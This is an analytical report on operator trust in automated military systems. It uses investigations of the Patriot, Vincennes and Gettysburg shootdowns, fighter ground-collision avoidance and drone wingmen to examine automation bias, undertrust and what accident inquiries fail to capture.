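Air-defence crews have worked for decades under orders that let a machine fire within limits set beforehand. Patriot, a US Army missile system, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, can track, classify and engage targets with little human help. Crews using them have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft, and the investigations that followed are among the most detailed records of how operators decide in combat whether to trust a machine. Fighter pilots have had a better experience with software that takes control of the aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground.

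### How the Army came to trust Patriot

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces this logic in *Patriot Wars* to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles both fly and are easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

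That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for manual engagement. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent after the war and placed unwarranted trust in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Success against Scuds was evidence that Patriot could engage missiles, but little evidence that it could tell a missile from an aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, the Army's trust lacked functional specificity.

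According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

### The Tornado, March 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.

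The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They could see little else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. Coalition aircraft used a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio challenge. The system used two types of signal, and the battery lacked the codes for one of them. It could send the other, encrypted challenge, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault and did not reply. The Tornado's crew didn't know about the fault, probably because a power failure had disabled the IFF without setting off a cockpit warning.

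The crew had only one threatening track and one decision to make, but they had about a minute to make it. They relied on Patriot's label and on the missing IFF reply. Patriot had already used the missing reply to classify the track, so it gave the crew no independent check on the label. A call to someone with a wider view of the airspace might have exposed the error.

The British board of inquiry listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, the missing communications and the Tornado's IFF fault among the contributory factors. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, and found no negligence, according to American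 Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, some units put their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode without firing, which let commanders check each target a second time. On 2 April this precaution failed, and a Patriot missile killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in his F/A-18.

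In Hawley's 2017 account, interference between radars produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker then searched for a target and found the F/A-18.

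The officer could see the reported missile but either did not know what mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The situation was more complex than the Tornado's because several units and settings now came between the order and the launch. The officer relied on the standby arrangement to keep the decision with a human. Trust in the classification was part of the problem, but the officer also misjudged what the machine would do next. Even a perfect record of identifying missiles would not have prevented that failure of predictability.

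Accounts of this shootdown differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports the official finding that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The public summary did not explain why the batteries made the mistake. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley himself described the aircraft as misclassified, without mentioning a false track. The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If Patriot mislabelled a real aircraft, better identification might have saved it, but if nothing was at the reported position, the crew needed a way to check whether the track was real.

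### How much trust Patriot deserved

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and its crews' training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war.

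Suppose, as an invented example, that Patriot recognises every real missile and mistakes an aircraft for one on only 1 sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties with 9 real missiles, it would give about 4 false alarms and 9 correct warnings, so a "missile" label would be right 69% of the time. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, the label would be right more than 99% of the time. A crew that learned to trust the label in the war with 900 missiles would trust it far too much in the war with 9, even though the software is the same.

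The Army Research Laboratory team that studied the shootdowns in 2004 blamed both the system's design and the crews' uncritical reliance on automation, a tendency that experimenters call automation bias. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the result. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, who had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Hawley concludes that crews must build trust gradually from experience and learn in which situations the system needs more scrutiny, which in this report's terms means improving the resolution of their trust rather than lowering it.

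The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, first responded much more bluntly. After the second shootdown, it barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. No more missiles came, so the policy did no harm, but it replaced too much reliance with what could have been far too little. A later modification, called Weapon Safe, was more precise, requiring the operator's consent to each engagement while leaving the launchers ready.

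Training has been harder to change. Hawley reports that crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question Patriot's labels. But training is not much longer, he says, and soldiers still leave their posts before they become expert. In tests of new software, crews continued to make similar mistakes when events did not follow the script. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its settings.

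### The Vincennes, July 1988

The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board, after the ship's combat system had measured the aircraft's movements correctly and people had misreported them. The incident therefore fits poorly with Patriot as a case of too much trust in automation, though the two are often grouped together.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis tapes. The table compares the ship's report from soon after the shootdown with what the tapes show for the moments around firing.

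| | Reported by the ship | Recorded by Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,000 to 13,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| IFF signal | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | The airliner's own code throughout |

The misidentification began with a quirk of the IFF equipment. After selecting an aircraft, an operator had to keep moving the interrogation area by hand to follow it. The operator who selected Flight 655 left the area for about 90 seconds over Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport from which the flight had just taken off. The equipment picked up a military code there, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14.

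The captain and senior officers worked mainly from large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show changes in its altitude. Altitude appeared on smaller read-outs at their consoles. One petty officer repeatedly reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own read-out would have shown it climbing.

Meanwhile the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and it heeled sharply as it turned at 30 knots to aim the other. About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire, and the captain knew of the aircraft for less than four of those minutes. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas.

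Under this pressure, the officers relied on each other instead of their read-outs. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on the report of a descent without checking the read-out in front of him. He later testified, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain had great confidence in this adviser. A questionnaire about trust in Aegis would have missed the officers' trust in the people reading it, which mattered most.

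Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that stress and expectation had probably led the petty officer to distort the data unconsciously to fit an attack, a process the report calls "scenario fulfillment". He also concluded that the captain might not have fired on the airliner if he had relied on Aegis alone for tactical information.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because an unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship and would not answer. Both endorsed the finding that the captain had acted reasonably on what he had been told. Crowe nevertheless recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending,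 so that officers would not have to look from one display to another.

### The Gettysburg, December 2024

A more recent shootdown involved another Aegis cruiser and a different mistake about the system. On 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

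The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the data link that shares aircraft positions had also been unreliable. The returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier group. The watch had recently changed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, although "multiple data points" should have shown them that the aircraft were friendly.

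Several other things made the situation harder to judge. The Houthis had responded to American strikes sooner than expected, and commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. The *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Its crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

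Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's investigation as finding an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and IFF were working. How much that belief matters is easy to underestimate. Suppose that 10% of the unknown contacts near the carrier are hostile, that hostile ones never answer an IFF challenge, and that friendly ones fail to answer 2% of the time when the equipment works. If a contact doesn't answer, the chance that it is hostile is:

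0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 85%

If the ship's IFF has failed, no contact appears to answer, so silence is not evidence either way and the chance stays at 10%. The operator's screen looks the same whether or not the IFF is working. One sentence about the IFF at the handover could therefore have changed how the operator interpreted every silent contact.

The carrier group's lawyer, who was elsewhere in the group, did see the mistake. Air Force Times reports that the lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had called a cruise missile, at about the time a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch still did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes later.

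Investigators held the captain responsible, finding that his decision was wrong given all the information available and that he had little awareness of the situation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to too little joint training, too little challenge from the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion in the group. It mentions neither the IFF nor reliance on technology, so someone who read only the summary would conclude that the crew was the whole problem. But officials told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown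 correcting faults in Aegis.

### Fighter pilots and automatic ground avoidance

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) on American fighters has a much narrower job. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control. There is no time to ask for consent, and the pilot may be unconscious or looking elsewhere. But the system does not have to identify an enemy, and pulling up is nearly always safer than staying on course.

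Pilots usually know immediately what the system did, and often whether it was right. An unnecessary pull-up, which pilots call a nuisance activation, interrupts a manoeuvre they meant to make. Interviews with F-16 pilots have linked trust in the system to reliable performance without such interference, familiarity, an understanding of how it behaves, and a convincing reason for having it.

Few pilots will ever experience a save themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the system saves one aircraft every 100,000 flight hours and causes one nuisance activation every 1,000. A pilot with 836 hours would have had 0.8 nuisance activations on average and less than a 1% chance of having been saved. From personal experience, that pilot would learn mainly about the system's faults, and evidence of its value would have to come from other people. This may be why videos of real saves have raised pilots'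 trust. Videos can also raise it too far, because a squadron that watches only saves doesn't learn when the system can't help. Showing failures as well would help pilots judge how much to trust the system.

Researchers later interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots at 11 operational units about two systems they did not yet have. One would prevent collisions between aircraft in the same automatic way. Pilots worried mainly that it might be unreliable or might interfere when they needed to fly close to another aircraft, for example in combat training. F-22 pilots also feared that it could put them at a disadvantage in a fight. After the interviews, most of the pilots could talk to an expert on the system, and a test video of a close, high-speed pass seemed to raise their trust almost immediately. This evidence is anecdotal because nobody measured trust before and after.

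The other system was an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would follow a human flight leader's commands. Pilots worried most about the added workload, and also about reliability and the lack of a human to make decisions. These worries fit the wingman's job, which would involve choosing among many actions, whereas a collision-avoidance system does only one thing. The flight leader would also have to supervise the wingman while flying. The pilots were responding to short written descriptions, so their answers show what they would want to know before trusting such an aircraft, but can't show whether they would trust it correctly once it flew.

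### Sharing the sky with drones

Naval aviators have more direct experience of flying near drones, though the accounts are personal. Smith, a former commander of a Navy patrol squadron, wrote in *Trusting Autonomous Systems* in 2015 that most naval aviators no longer believed drones were trying to kill them, but that this was not the same as trusting them. Smith described crews who routinely left their assigned airspace or arranged new airspace in flight to stay clear of drones.

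One of Smith's examples concerns observability. When a drone loses its link to its operator, it follows a programmed route until it regains contact. Telling nearby crews that this has happened helps them because they then know that nobody is steering the drone. The news also makes aviators uneasy, according to Smith, but their unease can itself improve safety.

Another example shows how hard it is to say whether the aviators' caution was undertrust. After several near collisions with drones in 2010, a commander grounded the crewed aircraft at one remote base until he was satisfied that the control tower and the drones' operators, half a world away, would follow procedures better. Those aviators had good reason to keep their distance, and they doubted the people and procedures behind the drones as much as the machines. Smith therefore expects trust to depend heavily on who controls a drone,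 such as a pilot in the same formation or a stranger in another unit.

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute makes a similar argument based on how aviators learn to trust each other and their aircraft. A pilot trusts an unfamiliar jet partly because a known person has inspected it and signed for it. The article proposes that robotics specialists do the same for autonomous wingmen, and that aviators start training with them in flight school. It also recommends software that can recognise conditions likely to impair its decisions. The proposals are sensible, but neither article measured trust.

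The Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, aimed to increase pilots' trust in combat software, using dogfights as the test. In 2023 its software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, against a crewed F-16. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to fire. Kendall was promoting uncrewed wingmen at the time, and his opinion after one flight does not show how much pilots trust the software. Success in a dogfight is evidence only that the software is trustworthy in similar dogfights.

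The same distinction applies to collaborative combat aircraft, the Air Force's current name for uncrewed wingmen, and to software that helps staff find targets. The first prototypes of the aircraft flew in 2025, and NATO bought one such software product, the Maven Smart System, the same year. A purchase shows that commanders expect to use a system, but it doesn't show that the staff who use it have well-calibrated trust in it.

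### What investigations leave out

The shootdowns can show how overreliance happens but not how often, because by definition each one is a case in which someone acted on a wrong identification. If a Patriot crew doubts a label and waits, and the supposed missile turns out to be a returning Tornado, there is no wreckage and probably no inquiry. Suppose that crews receive 100 wrong labels and reject 98 of them. Investigators would study the other two and find misplaced reliance in both. If crews had rejected none, investigators would likewise find misplaced reliance in every case they studied.

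They also leave out most undertrust. An operator who distrusts a good system may lose a ship to a missile the system could have stopped, but investigators can attribute the loss to undertrust only if they can show that the system would have worked. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical attack in which a destroyer's crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing, and the missiles arrive before anyone can give it. The scenario is reasonable, but it doesn't show how a commander should weigh that risk against the risk of another Flight 655.

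The investigators inferred trust from training, testimony and actions. None measured it at the time of the decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to trust the system, but they also had permission to defend themselves and believed that a missile was a minute away, so a crew with serious doubts about the label might have fired too. Testimony is also unreliable. Several members of the *Vincennes*'s crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing. According to the tapes, the airliner fell through that height about half a minute after the missiles hit it, so some of them may have remembered a number they saw later. Crowe's first public statements repeated the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that he described the plane as diving and outside its normal air corridor,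 but the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

Hindsight makes the right choice look easier than it was. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The *Gettysburg* investigators likewise judged the captain against all the information available to him, which was more than he had noticed or had time to combine. That standard is fair for deciding what a ship should be able to do, but less useful for deciding whether a typical captain with the same screens and reports would have held fire.

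Predictions made before an accident avoid this problem. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about Patriot's automatic mode, and after the 2003 shootdowns a member of the investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened. That makes his explanation more convincing than one written afterwards. But it is a single warning, remembered because it came true, and it does not establish that crews' trust mattered more than the other causes. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor display or an overbroad classification rule can cause crews to misjudge how far to trust a system. They lead to different remedies, however, because retraining the crew would not have narrowed Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile.

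Past incidents also change how later crews behave. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in 1987, commanders there received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the *Stark* attack among the things on the *Vincennes* captain's mind when he fired a year later. A navy that learns from one accident at a time may therefore go from being too reluctant to fire to being too willing.

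The Navy could test these explanations by replaying the tapes from the *Vincennes* or the *Gettysburg*, with identifying details changed, to crews who don't know the outcome, mixed with recordings in which the contact was hostile. If most crews fired on the nonhostile aircraft, the displays and procedures would need to change. If most held fire, investigators would have better grounds for saying that the original crew should have done the same. The Navy could also show some crews the altitude trend, or tell them that the IFF had failed, to measure how much each piece of information changes their decisions.
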